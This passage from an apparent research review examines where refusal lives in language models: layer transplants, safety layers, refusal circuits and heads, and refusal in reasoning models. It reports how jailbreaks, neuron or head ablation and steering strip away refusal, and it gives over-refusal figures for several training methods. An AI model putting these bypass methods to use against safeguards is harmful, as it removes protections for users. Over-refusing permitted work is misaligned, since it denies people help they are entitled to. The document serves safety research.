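Weng and colleagues chose prompts on which each model had already failed, so the rates without a reminder are higher than the models' usual error rates. This selection also exaggerates the benefit of any change, because a prompt chosen for producing one result will often produce another when something is added to it. A reminder to be helpful shouldn't protect against jailbreaks, yet it lowered their success from 96% to 68%. The further drop to 35% with Sentinel is better evidence that Sentinel adds safety reminders where they are needed. Sentinel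 also led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests than the safety reminder alone.

The value of combining recognition with refusal writing is less clear. When Weng and colleagues reduced the classifier's input to the two averages, P and D, the mean of the three error rates rose from 30.3% to 39.3%, almost the same as the 39.5% from adding the safety reminder to every prompt. Most of Sentinel's advantage over that simple rule therefore comes from the detailed readings of individual layers. Using both averages was better than using the better one alone by a mean of 1.5 percentage points.

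The tests also put all versions of a request in either the training set or the evaluation set, but prompts from the same attack method could appear in both. The classifier had therefore usually seen other prompts from the same four attacks. It has not been tested on a new kind of jailbreak, particularly one that leaves both signals looking normal.

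## What safety training changes, and in which layers

Late MLP layers contribute more to refusal after post-training. This could be because training changed their own weights, or only because it changed their input. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every prompt. A layer's input and output are activations, the numbers a model computes from its weights for each prompt.

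Suppose a middle layer produces a harm signal *s*, and a late layer adds 2 × (*s* − 2) to the model's preference for "Sorry" over "Sure" whenever *s* is above 2. Before safety training, *s* is 1 on a harmful prompt, so the late layer adds nothing. If training changes the middle layer so that *s* rises to 3, the late layer adds 2, even though its own weights haven't changed. If training instead leaves *s* at 1 and lowers the late layer's threshold from 2 to 0, it also adds 2.

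The late layer's output is the same whether training changed the middle layer or the late layer, so measuring that output can't show which weights changed. Researchers can find out by copying single layers from the trained model into the untrained one. If training changed only the middle layer, copying that layer makes the untrained model refuse, while copying the late layer has no effect.

### Copying weights from safety-trained models

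Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, ran this kind of test on two pairs of models. In each pair, they replaced weights in the original model with the matching weights from its safety-trained version. The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after training on about 15,000 safety examples. The second is Llama-3.1-8B and a version fine-tuned on safety data.

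For each test set, the researchers kept 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. A transplant with no effect should therefore give about 0 refusals, and copying the whole safety-trained model should give about 30. They read every reply and counted only explicit refusals on grounds of harm.

| Weights copied | DeepSeek pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
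|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All MLP layers | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| All attention layers | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First half of the model | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the model | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every column, the MLP weights transferred far more refusals than the attention weights. On a later set of 100 harmful prompts, which Zong and colleagues used only with the DeepSeek pair, the counts were 61 for the MLP weights and 8 for the attention weights. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that Llama-2-7B-Chat stayed nearly as safe when its attention weights were replaced with its base model's.

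The comparison is uneven because the MLP layers contain about four times as many weights as the attention layers in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as many in the DeepSeek model. On AdvBench, the DeepSeek pair's attention weights transferred 10 refusals and its MLP weights transferred 27, so attention transferred more than a third as many refusals with about a seventh as many weights. Most of the transferable refusal is in the MLP layers, but the experiment doesn't show that a typical MLP weight matters more than a typical attention weight.

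In some cases, neither the MLP weights nor the attention weights are enough on their own. On SGXSTest, transplanting the Llama pair's MLP weights transferred 4 of 30 refusals, and transplanting its attention weights transferred none. Most of the other 26 refusals probably depend on both sets of weights changing together, or on weights that neither transplant included, such as the output matrix.

The last five layers transferred few refusals in the DeepSeek pair and none in the Llama pair. This is weaker evidence than it seems against refusal being stored in the late layers, because other groups of five layers did little better. On the set of 100 prompts, the first five, middle five and last five layers each transferred 8 refusals.

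The two pairs also differ in which half of the model the transferable refusal comes from. In the Llama pair, nearly all of it came from the first half. In the DeepSeek pair, the second half did at least as well as the first on every test, and on the larger set it transferred 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half.

The Llama pair may not isolate the effect of safety training. Zong and colleagues describe the safety-trained model as a fine-tune of the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B, but they call the model that receives its weights just Llama-3.1-8B. If that is the pretrained base model, the copied weights also include changes from ordinary instruction training.

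### Layers 8–11 and their combinations

To narrow down the location, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP layers into blocks of four. They started from the model without safety training, added whichever block gave the most refusals, and repeated this until they had added them all. They ran the search for each of the two pairs on each of the three sets of harmful prompts. All six searches chose layers 8–11 first. The paper calls this block mid-network, though it runs from a quarter to about two fifths of the way up.

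In four of the six searches, layers 8–11 ranked first by only one refusal, such as 10 to 9 on AdvBench. In the other two, they tied with other blocks on refusals and ranked first because they produced more of the other safe replies. In one of those ties, no block produced any refusals. The models generated text partly at random, so a lead of one could easily reverse in a second run. Ranking first in all six searches is more convincing than any of the margins, although searches on the same pair aren't independent. On the set of 100 prompts, layers 8–11 ranked first again, with 13 refusals to 11 for layers 20–23.

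Adding more safety-trained blocks did not always increase refusals. In the DeepSeek pair, refusals on TwinPrompt rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. In five of the six searches, adding a block lowered the count at least once. A block's effect also depended on which other blocks were present, most clearly for layers 20–23 of the Llama pair. Adding these layers last raised refusals on TwinPrompt from 12 to 21, but on SGXSTest, adding them while one other block was still missing lowered refusals from 8 to 4.

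Similar interactions appeared between single layers. On AdvBench, layer 8 of the DeepSeek pair transferred 6 refusals alone and layer 9 transferred 5, but the two together transferred only 2. Random variation could explain some of this. Another likely cause is that the layers were trained together, so a layer copied without its neighbours receives inputs it never received in training. A block that does little when copied alone may therefore still be important in the complete model.

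Transplanting the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. In the DeepSeek pair, the hybrid with the full MLP transplant refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the hybrid with the attention transplant. Zong and colleagues selected these prompts because the two original models disagreed on them, so the figures overstate how often the hybrids would refuse ordinary requests. When only layers 8–11 were transplanted, the hybrid refused 1 of the 100, but few correct refusals transferred either.

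### Safety layers

Earlier work also pointed to the middle of the network. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a few consecutive layers that are crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones, and locates them in two stages.

The first stage compares activations at the last token of different prompts, one layer at a time. In the lowest layers, the activations for a normal and a malicious prompt are about as similar as those for two normal prompts. In higher layers, the normal and malicious prompts differ more, until the difference stops growing. The layers where the difference grows give a first estimate.

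In the second stage, the researchers multiply the weights in a range of layers by a constant and count how many of 731 harmless questions the model refuses. The questions contain alarming words, such as one about how to kill a computer process. The researchers extend the range upward one layer at a time. With a constant above 1, refusals should increase while the added layers contribute to safety and decrease once they don't, so the peak in refusals marks the upper boundary of the safety layers.

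Baek's slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* list the final safety-layer ranges as layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B, 6–14 in Llama-2-7B, 6–11 in Gemma-2B and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini. The first three ranges include layers 8–11, the block that came first in the transplant searches.

The gap between normal and malicious prompts did not appear in the pretrained versions of these models, though Phi-3 could not be tested because it has no public pretrained version. Baek takes this as evidence that safety training creates the layers. But probes can separate harmful from harmless prompts in pretrained models too. The two results are compatible because a probe can use a small difference along one direction, while the similarity of two whole vectors changes noticeably only if the difference is large. Safety training may therefore enlarge a difference that already exists.

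*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) repeated both stages. The gap opened in similar layers with nine new sets of harmful prompts, but the scaling stage did not give consistent boundaries. The layer where refusals peaked varied with the harmless questions, between 16 and 29 in Llama 2 and between 13 and 28 in Llama 3. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge because the original scoring code was not available, and they could not reproduce the published number of refusals even for the unscaled Llama 2. The evidence for a middle zone is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact limits.

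Later fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusal. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that keeping the safety layers fixed during this fine-tuning preserved much of the model's safety without hurting its performance on the new task. Li and colleagues point out that freezing selected individual weights, as earlier work had done, did not stop fine-tuning attacks.

### How middle-layer weights could change late-layer output

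The growth in late MLP writing is consistent with the transplants. As in the example with the signal *s*, safety training could change weights in the middle of the model to strengthen a harm signal that later layers can already turn into "Sorry". Base models refuse some harmful requests, so their later layers must be able to do this to some extent.

Steering experiments fit this account. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction either in the layers where it was largest relative to the activations or in those where patching the residual stream had the strongest effect, which were mostly nearer the output. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to reason about safety, steering in the first set, layers 22–26, lowered the jailbreak success rate by 18.8 points. Steering in the second set, which included layers 37, 39 and 40, lowered it by only 5.8 points, and a signal added that late passes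 through fewer layers that can act on it.

The difference was even larger in Qwen3-8B, at 28.2 points against 10.8, but steering in the earlier layers also made the model's MMLU score fall sharply, so some of its apparent safety may have been incoherence. Gemma's MMLU score stayed stable.

Nobody has tested the crucial link by copying layers 8–11 into a model without safety training and measuring whether its late MLP layers then contribute more to refusal. The existing results also come from different kinds of training, because Weng and colleagues compared base models with the developers' own instruct versions, while Zong and colleagues used separate safety fine-tunes. Gemma's layers 22–26 are also more than halfway up the model, well above the block identified in the transplant searches. In the DeepSeek pair, weight changes in the second half of the model clearly mattered too, so strengthening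 an earlier signal can't be the whole explanation.

### The effect of the training method

The layers that safety training changes may also depend on the training method. Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of three models in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example replies. The second was supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each reply about whether the request is safe. The third was ORPO, a preference training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

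The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on the StrongREJECT test, followed by the percentage of refusals on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Supervised | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
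| Preference | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Adding reasoning reduced both kinds of error compared with plain supervised training. On a separate set of jailbreaks, though, attacks succeeded on 37–45% of prompts after training with reasoning, compared with 3–22% after preference training.

The methods also produced different refusal directions in the activations. In all three models, the directions from supervised and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the directions from supervised and preference training peaked roughly two thirds to four fifths of the way through the layers, while the one from training with reasoning grew gradually. This difference may be partly because a model trained to reason first doesn't need to prepare an apology at the end of the prompt.

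The most influential components also varied by model and training method. In Llama, the strongest component after supervised training was L30H25, an attention head that pushed against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was the MLP in layer 31, which pushed toward refusal. In Qwen, MLP layers had the largest effects with all three methods. In Gemma, supervised and preference training left many components with similar effects, and their ranking changed considerably when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts.

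These results do not show which weights training changed. The researchers examined components only in the five layers where patching the whole residual stream had the most effect, and that test favours layers near the output. The training sets also differed in size, as preference training used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000.

### Whether a search finds the same weights twice

If refusal has a fixed place in the weights, a search should find the same place no matter which harmful prompts it uses. Li and colleagues tested this by running each search method on ten sets of prompts and comparing that method's results across the sets. They did not test whether different methods find the same place.

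Besides safety layers, they tested three methods that select smaller parts. The first scores individual weights by how much they matter for producing refusals, with one of two formulas, SNIP or Wanda. The second, SafeNeuron, selects the rows or columns of weight matrices that matter on every harmful prompt in a set. The third, NLSR, selects weights from LoRA matrices, which are small additions that researchers can train without changing the model's original weights.

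The measure of agreement is the number of parts that appear in all ten selections, divided by the number that appear in at least one:

IoU = |S₀ ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ S₉| / |S₀ ∪ S₁ ∪ … ∪ S₉|

A value of 1 means the ten selections are identical. The researchers also repeated the calculation after removing parts that the same method selected as important for ordinary requests. The ranges cover the different models and thresholds.

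| Method | Overlap | Overlap without parts used for ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably identify a stable safety region. The result for NLSR in Mistral-7B, an overlap of 0.01, supports this, but comparing ten selections at once may make the other methods look less consistent than they are. Suppose each selection has 100 weights, of which 90 are common to all ten and 10 are unique to that selection. Together the selections contain 90 + 10 × 10 = 190 different weights, so the overlap is 90/190, or 0.47, even though any two selections share 90% of their weights.

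The fall in the second column shows that many of the weights a method selects consistently also matter for ordinary requests, perhaps because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. The selection of the remaining weights depends more on the data. When each set of prompts covered a single type of harm, the SNIP and Wanda selections overlapped more for sets with similar meanings, with correlations of 0.51–0.77, compared with only 0.12–0.28 for SafeNeuron.

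### Refusal neurons before safety training

Different selections could also be interchangeable, so low overlap would not necessarily mean that the search had failed. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in models without safety training. It searched three base models for a refusal circuit, using the same kind of on-off switches as *SafeSeek* but only on neurons in the MLP layers. Llama-3-8B has just over a million such neurons.

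The circuits contained 0.74–0.80% of the neurons. On harmful requests held out from the search, the intact base models refused 48% (Llama-3-8B), 35% (Qwen-2.5-7B) and 16% (Mistral-7B). Each model refused every request when only its circuit's MLP neurons were active, and none when the circuit was removed. On another set, removing the circuit raised the attack success rate from 33–48% to 88–91%. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

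The removal results are good evidence that base models already contain neurons that their refusals depend on. The 100% refusal rate is less convincing because choosing among a million switches is a kind of training, so the search may have assembled a circuit that refuses instead of finding one that the model normally uses. The test also used only harmful requests, as did the matching test in *SafeSeek*, so a model that refused everything would pass.

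*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) found that individual MLP neurons can control refusal in seven chat models. Four of those models have public base versions, in which the same neurons already responded to harmful prompts before safety training. Pretraining seems to supply some of what refusal needs, as the heads shared by Llama 2 and Vicuna also suggested.

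Independent searches of the same model found circuits that could each produce refusals but shared only 26% of their neurons. Redundancy can therefore explain at least some of the disagreement between searches.

Yu and colleagues also followed the circuit through the early stages of safety training in Llama-3-8B, starting each search from the previous circuit. The overlap between successive circuits fell from 98% to 78% over 20 saved versions of the model. They interpret this as the circuit gradually changing during training. But with so many circuits available, a search might move from one to another even when the weights have hardly changed. Restarting the search from the same circuit on an unchanged model would show how much of the difference between circuits comes from the search itself.

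### Training or editing only the located parts

If these neurons are the right place for safety training, training only them should work better than training others. To test this, Yu and colleagues found a circuit before safety training and then trained only its neurons. They compared this with unrestricted LoRA training, with training the same number of random neurons, and with SN-Tune, an existing method that trains neurons selected for safety.

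The table shows the results of supervised training on refusals. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate on HarmBench, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts refused. The Mistral model in this comparison is an instruct version.

| What they trained | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3 / 0.8 | 34.0 / 5.2 | 39.6 / 0.8 |
| Unrestricted LoRA | 17.0 / 18.8 | 0.6 / 28.4 | 0.6 / 7.6 |
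| SN-Tune neurons | 0.0 / 86.4 | 4.4 / 42.0 | 5.0 / 25.6 |
| Random neurons | 18.9 / 2.8 | 20.8 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 5.2 |
| Refusal circuit | 5.7 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 6.8 | 2.5 / 5.6 |

Training the circuit gave the best balance. Its advantage over training random neurons held across four training runs, with average attack success rates of 5–11% compared with 13–20%. But training random neurons still prevented about half or more of the previously successful attacks in these runs. Refusal can evidently develop in many places, so successfully training it in one place does not show that ordinary safety training uses the same place.

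The circuit-trained Llama model avoided refusing harmless prompts partly by continuing to answer harmful prompts that closely resemble them. On these harmful prompts, supervised training of the circuit lowered the attack success rate only from 64.5% to 62.0%, while unrestricted training lowered it to 50.5%.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used a located circuit to make chat models refuse one category of request at a time. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each output of an MLP layer affects refusal, then selected the highest-scoring outputs in every layer. Next, they trained two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, changing only the selected weights (usually under 5% of the model). One copy learned to refuse and the other to comply. The final weights are

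θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ is the original model, θ⁺ the refusing copy, θ⁻ the complying copy, and α the strength of the edit.

The tests covered six models and five categories: crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content. Refusal rates in the target category ranged from 1% to 65% before the edit and from 24% to 94% after it, while refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 1.0% and 10.6%. When the edit targeted crime in Llama-3.2-3B, the model refused 80.4% of crime prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones. With a similar edit that lacked the restriction, it refused 80.8% of crime prompts and 37.4% of harmless ones. The restriction did not fully protect the model's other abilities, and its MMLU score fell from 61.7 to 55.7 after the restricted crime edit.

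Kasliwal and colleagues checked the location by repeating the edit in two models using the lowest-scoring outputs. The table gives the percentage of refusals in the target category, then on harmless prompts.

| Category | Gemma-3-4B: highest-scoring | Gemma-3-4B: lowest-scoring | Llama-3.2-3B: highest-scoring | Llama-3.2-3B: lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88.2 / 1.2 | 91.0 / 12.8 | 80.4 / 1.8 | 91.2 / 23.8 |
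| Hate | 86.4 / 1.0 | 89.2 / 1.6 | 79.2 / 1.0 | 59.0 / 1.2 |
| Health | 47.2 / 1.0 | 82.8 / 36.4 | 34.4 / 3.4 | 21.0 / 1.3 |
| Legal | 24.4 / 2.8 | 82.0 / 37.6 | 27.8 / 4.8 | 7.6 / 0.2 |
| Sexual | 93.8 / 4.6 | 84.6 / 15.4 | 52.0 / 6.2 | 12.8 / 1.0 |

Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that the method finds the functional core of refusal. Their results support this better in Llama than in Gemma. In five of the ten comparisons, editing the lowest-scoring outputs produced more refusals in the target category than editing the highest-scoring ones, but usually also much more over-refusal. The choice of outputs therefore had a more consistent effect on how selectively the models refused than on whether they could learn to refuse. The experiment can't show which layers matter, because the method selects the same fraction of outputs in every layer.

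## Components that favour answering, and refusal in reasoning models

Strengthening the components that produce refusals can change whether a model refuses, and so can weakening those that push toward an answer. One component that pushes toward an answer is the affirmation head L26H04, which He and colleagues found by attribution alone. Attribution can mislead about which components oppose refusal, and interventions are a better guide. MLP layers that Siu and colleagues described as writing against refusal turned out to support it when tested.

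### Continuation heads

Deng and colleagues looked for attention heads that favour refusing and heads that favour answering. They used two versions of each harmful request, with the same words but a different prompt structure. The second version is a jailbreak that encourages the model to continue a text instead of responding to a request. Llama-2-7B-Chat never gave a harmful answer to the first version, but it answered 16–58% of requests in the second, depending on the test set. Deng and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives models a strong tendency to continue text, which safety training has to overcome.

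They used path patching to find the heads responsible. They swapped one head's activation at a time between the two runs, left the other components alone, and scored the change in the next-token probabilities:

Δ = D_KL(P_refused ‖ P_jailbreak) − D_KL(P_refused ‖ P_patched)

The paper describes copying the jailbreak activation into the refusing run, but then a head with no effect would make the second term zero and get the highest possible score. The formula makes sense if the activation is copied from the refusing run into the jailbroken one, so that a high score means the head's normal activation brings the jailbroken model closer to refusing.

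Deng and colleagues then set each of the ten top-ranked heads to zero while the model read the jailbreak. They called a head a safety head if this increased harmful answers, as with L27H7, and a continuation head if it decreased them, as with L13H17. The table gives the attack success rate when they altered three heads of the same kind.

| Test set | Unaltered | Safety heads × 5 | Continuation heads × 0 | Continuation heads × 5 |
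|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16% | 4% | 11% | 64% |
| JailbreakBench | 24% | 16% | 20% | 63% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 16% | 44% | 92% |

(The paper also gives the unaltered JailbreakBench rate as 26%.)

These interventions support the idea of competing heads, but removing the continuation heads' output lowered the jailbreak success rate by only 4–14 points, while multiplying it by five raised the rate by 34–48. Most of the successful jailbreaks evidently didn't need these three heads. Multiplying the output by five also puts it far outside its usual range, and the comparison with random heads covers only removal. The scoring rules covered only the first 32 tokens, so a reply that turned into a refusal later could still count as a success.

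Single heads matter less on plain harmful requests. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that zeroing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left its refusal rate unchanged. Deng and colleagues found that zeroing one safety head raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 16% to 21%. The two experiments used different models, and the models also differed in how likely they were to refuse before any head was zeroed. A model that is very likely to refuse can lose one head without changing its reply, whereas a jailbreak may bring the probabilities of refusing and answering close enough for one head to change the outcome.

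The safety heads also seem to have different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether a request was harmful, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. In Llama, removing the safety heads cut the share of harmful requests judged harmful from 89% to 52%, and multiplying their output by five raised it to 96%. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing them changed nothing, but the same multiplication lowered the share from 97% to 45%. They conclude that Llama's safety heads recognise harm, while Qwen's carry out the refusal and therefore promote "No". This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the refusal direction can produce "No" even when the correct answer is "Certainly".

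### Whether the decision forms during reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before the visible answer, so it can settle on whether to refuse after the prompt ends. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) tested when that outcome becomes fixed. They studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to reason about safety rules through reinforcement learning, and three distilled models, which learned from the output of larger models. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, each model generated five chains of reasoning, then five answers from each chain. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

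If the reasoning determines the outcome, answers that follow the same reasoning should agree, even when answers to the same prompt differ. Suppose every answer after one piece of reasoning scores 0 and every answer after another scores 1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 across all the answers but 0 among answers that follow the same reasoning. Every model had some prompts close to this pattern. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation with the reasoning fixed averaged 0.003.

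Splitting answers into groups of equal size can't raise their average standard deviation, so a small fall would be weak evidence, but a fall from about 0.5 to about 0 is strong evidence that the reasoning affects the choice. Because this intervention is on the text, it can't identify which components respond to it. It also provides little evidence about prompts that a model always refuses, because the model could have decided to refuse those before it began to reason.

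To find which sentences in the reasoning decided the outcome, Yamaguchi and colleagues took, for each model, 32 prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from that point. The first sentence often fixed the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome gradually became more certain.

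Small differences in that first sentence could greatly affect compliance. On a request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 after one opening that treated the question as the model's own, and 0.00 after one that described someone else asking. The pattern isn't strict, since another opening of the first kind averaged 0.18. The openings had broadly similar effects in a second model distilled from the same teacher, so both models may have learned these associations from that teacher. In these cases the decision is still shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense, but it depends on the first words of the reasoning rather than those of the answer.

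### Refusal in the activations and in the written reasoning

Removing the refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests, typically by 5–30% of their original value. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports weaker results for GPT-OSS-20B. A direction taken from the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers, and one from the last reasoning token turned none. A direction averaged over the whole reasoning removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues show a coherent harmful answer from the same model. The two studies therefore differ on how often the method works, perhaps because they used different prompts, layers and checks for coherence.

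Part of the difficulty is that the reasoning stays in the context and can restore a signal that researchers have removed. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of the reasoning from that of the activations in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For 100 harmful requests that the model had refused, they steered its activations toward answering while keeping, deleting or regenerating its reasoning. The table shows the results at the best layer for steering.

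| Reasoning before the answer | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Regenerated under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Regenerated under steering | No | 48% |

Yang, Meier and colleagues conclude that the activations and the written reasoning jointly maintain refusal. The last row supports this most clearly, because changing the reasoning alone reversed nearly half of the refusals. The 70% figure is harder to interpret without knowing how many requests the model would answer with neither reasoning nor steering. The model had refused all 100 requests after reasoning, so the original reasoning probably argued for refusal. Reasoning that argued for helping would presumably make the model more likely to answer.

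### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* uses a linear probe to give each token of the reasoning a refusal score, the estimated probability that the model will refuse. In poorly aligned models, such as the distilled DeepSeek models, the score on harmful requests rises and levels off during the reasoning, then drops sharply at the final reasoning tokens, just before the answer. The paper calls this drop the refusal cliff and interprets it as suppression of an existing intention to refuse. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3, show little or no drop.

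The probe is better at detecting the drop than at showing that the model earlier intended to refuse. Its training examples of refusal all came from harmful prompts, and its examples of ordinary answers all came from harmless ones. A high score partway through the reasoning could therefore mean that the model has recognised harm, or only that it is writing about a harmful subject. The training activations also came from the final token, after the reasoning had closed, so the probe's readings are most trustworthy at the end of the drop. The paper reports a larger drop in deeper layers, but the probe was trained on the last layer and might fit lower ones poorly.

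To find the cause, the researchers passed each head's output at the cliff through the probe separately. This is direct attribution with the probe's direction in place of the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure", so it is also biased toward components near the end of the network. A few heads, scattered across the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores, and the researchers call these refusal suppression heads.

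Removing these heads gives better evidence that they matter. Removing 3% of heads, about 31 in a model with 1,024, brought the attack success rate below 10%. Without any removal, the two smaller DeepSeek models give harmful replies to 31–32% of JailbreakBench prompts. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the probe's refusal score, but the researchers did not remove that many when generating replies, because removing too many can make the text collapse, and a harm classifier would count collapsed text as safe.

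The researchers also used the cliff to choose training data. They measured how far the score fell on each of about 40,000 safety examples and trained the models on the 700 with the largest falls. On JailbreakBench, attack success dropped to 5.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.0% in the 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% after training on the full set. The main comparison doesn't include 700 random examples, so this efficiency may be partly because models need little data to relearn refusal.

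### A drop at the start of the reasoning

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the drop at the start of the reasoning instead. They took refusal directions from safety heads in ordinary instruct models and applied them to distilled reasoning models from the same families. Steering confirmed that the directions still affected refusal. On harmful prompts, the signal was partly similar in both kinds of model while they read the request, but it fell sharply in the reasoning models at the first token they generated.

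At that token, however, the instruct model is beginning its reply, often with a refusal, while the reasoning model is beginning its reasoning, nearly always with "Okay" or "Alright", even when it later refuses. We would therefore expect a lower refusal signal in the reasoning model at that point. Weng and colleagues similarly found that refusal writing stayed low during reasoning and jumped at the start of the answer. So the comparison doesn't show that the reasoning model has lost its ability to refuse.

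The interventions show that the position still matters. Starting the reasoning with one safety-related word reduced the attack success rate from 49% to 20% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 37% to 4% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Adding the refusal direction at the same point lowered the rates to 15% and 7%. A trained token placed there lowered them to 5% and 2%, but a token trained for the front of the prompt gave no protection. The token at the start of the reasoning also raised over-refusal, from 13% to 37% in the Qwen-based model and from 5% to 12% in the Llama-based one.

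These results are compatible with the refusal cliff. The opening of the reasoning can steer the rest toward helping or declining, and attention heads that attend to the finished reasoning can still suppress refusal before the answer. Nobody has shown that the drop in refusal signal at one end of the reasoning causes the drop at the other.

### Refusal heads that read an empty reasoning span

Some models let users switch reasoning off. In Qwen3, the template then contains an empty span in place of the reasoning. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that four Qwen3 models gave harmful replies to 14–23% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 7–15% with it off. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* similarly reports more refusals when researchers cut the reasoning short.

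Yan and colleagues used probes to compare Qwen3-4B with reasoning on and off. The probes easily separated harmful from harmless requests in both modes. With reasoning off, they could also separate requests the model would refuse from those it would answer, most clearly in later layers at the empty reasoning span. With reasoning on, refused and answered requests overlapped when the researchers averaged over the reasoning tokens, though averaging could hide a signal at a few decisive sentences.

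Yan and colleagues then looked for heads whose strongest attention moved to the empty span when reasoning was off. One example is L10H16, which otherwise attended mostly to the template's "assistant" token. Most of these heads are in the lower layers. Removing them reduced the refusal signal more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from each layer. Because the effect was measured with a probe, it doesn't show that the model would start answering harmful requests.

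The name "refusal heads" may also be inaccurate, because the search used only harmful requests. It would select a head that attends to the empty span on every request, even one for a recipe. Testing the heads on harmless requests would show whether they respond to harm or just to the template.

The lower-layer heads are compatible with the findings about late layers. Yan and colleagues selected heads by where they attend, a criterion that doesn't favour components near the output. The probe detected refusal mostly above layer 22 of 36, but lower heads could collect information from the template that later layers turn into a refusal, much as the attention layers in Weng and colleagues' study affected refusal through later MLP layers. The suppression heads at the refusal cliff were found in different models, by a search for direct effects on a last-layer probe.

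### Refusal and multiple-choice answers

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied what happens to the refusal signal when a model may reply only with a letter and so can't begin with "Sorry" without breaking the format. They gave 129 two-option questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement that the user intended harm.

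The model still distinguished the correct option internally, as a feature associated with correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The problem arose in the attention heads that normally copy the right answer forward. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing its key with the current token's query, and this score is a sum over pairs of query and key features. Goel and colleagues traced the disruption to a query feature they call "refuse and redirect", which lowers attention to tokens where harm-detection features are active.

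Suppose the right option gets a score of 3 for being correct and the wrong option gets 0. If the refusal feature subtracts 4 from the right option, where harm detection is stronger, and 1 from the wrong one, both end at −1 and the head favours neither. This fits an accuracy of 48%, which is close to chance. A model that reliably avoided the right answer would score close to zero.

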